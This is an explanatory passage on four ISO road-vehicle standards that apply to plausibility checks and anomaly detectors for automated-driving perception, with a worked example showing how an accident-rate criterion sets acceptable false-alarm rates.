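Four documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to such checks. They differ mainly in the causes of danger they cover.

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a defective chip or a programming error. Its sixth part, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), sets requirements for specifying, designing, integrating and testing safety-related software. These requirements apply to a plausibility check that the vehicle relies on for safety, so engineers have to show, for instance, that the check calculates sideways speed correctly and keeps running when the object list is empty. Part 6 does not address nominal performance, which includes how well a fault-free neural network recognises pedestrians.

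ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers that second problem, the danger from systems whose specification or performance is insufficient even if nothing is broken. A ghost from an intact network is one example. Developers have to evaluate known dangerous scenarios and the risk from unknown ones. The measures listed in the standard include simulation, long-term driving, injecting conditions that may trigger an error, and monitoring incidents after release. Deliberate attacks fall under a separate standard.

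Developers also need an acceptance criterion. ISO's example is one accident per X kilometres, with X derived from traffic statistics. Such a criterion can be used to limit false alarms. Suppose a company accepts one collision from needless hard braking per 10 million kilometres, and one in 10,000 such brakings leads to a collision. The car may then brake hard needlessly once per 1,000 kilometres. At an average of 50 km/h and 300 checks per second, that is once in 20 hours, or once in 21.6 million checks. A false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore far too high for a check that triggers hard braking by itself.

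ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to artificial intelligence. It applies whether AI performs a function or serves as a safety mechanism, so it covers both a learned anomaly detector and the network it monitors. It has sections on choosing metrics and thresholds, virtual and physical testing, and collecting data after release. ISO considers detailed requirements impossible because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Each developer must instead make a reasoned case, with evidence, that its particular system is safe. A check's measured detection and false alarm rates would be part of that evidence.

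ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), covers the automated driving system as a whole. It gives guidance on design, testing and work after release for vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions, with or without a person ready to take over. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these vehicles.

All four documents are current, but ISO plans to revise them. A draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes such as verification and change management, went to a 12-week ballot in October 2026. The successor to ISO 21448 was still a working draft in July, according to ISO.

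Testing continues after the vehicle is released. ISO/PAS 8800 includes retraining and renewed validation, and Ferreira and colleagues recommend repeating evaluations periodically because road conditions change. The perception software changes too. If a retrained network no longer reports floating cars, the check for them catches no errors but still raises false alarms on steep roads. AUTOSAR warns that outdated or undocumented checks in production software are a risk.
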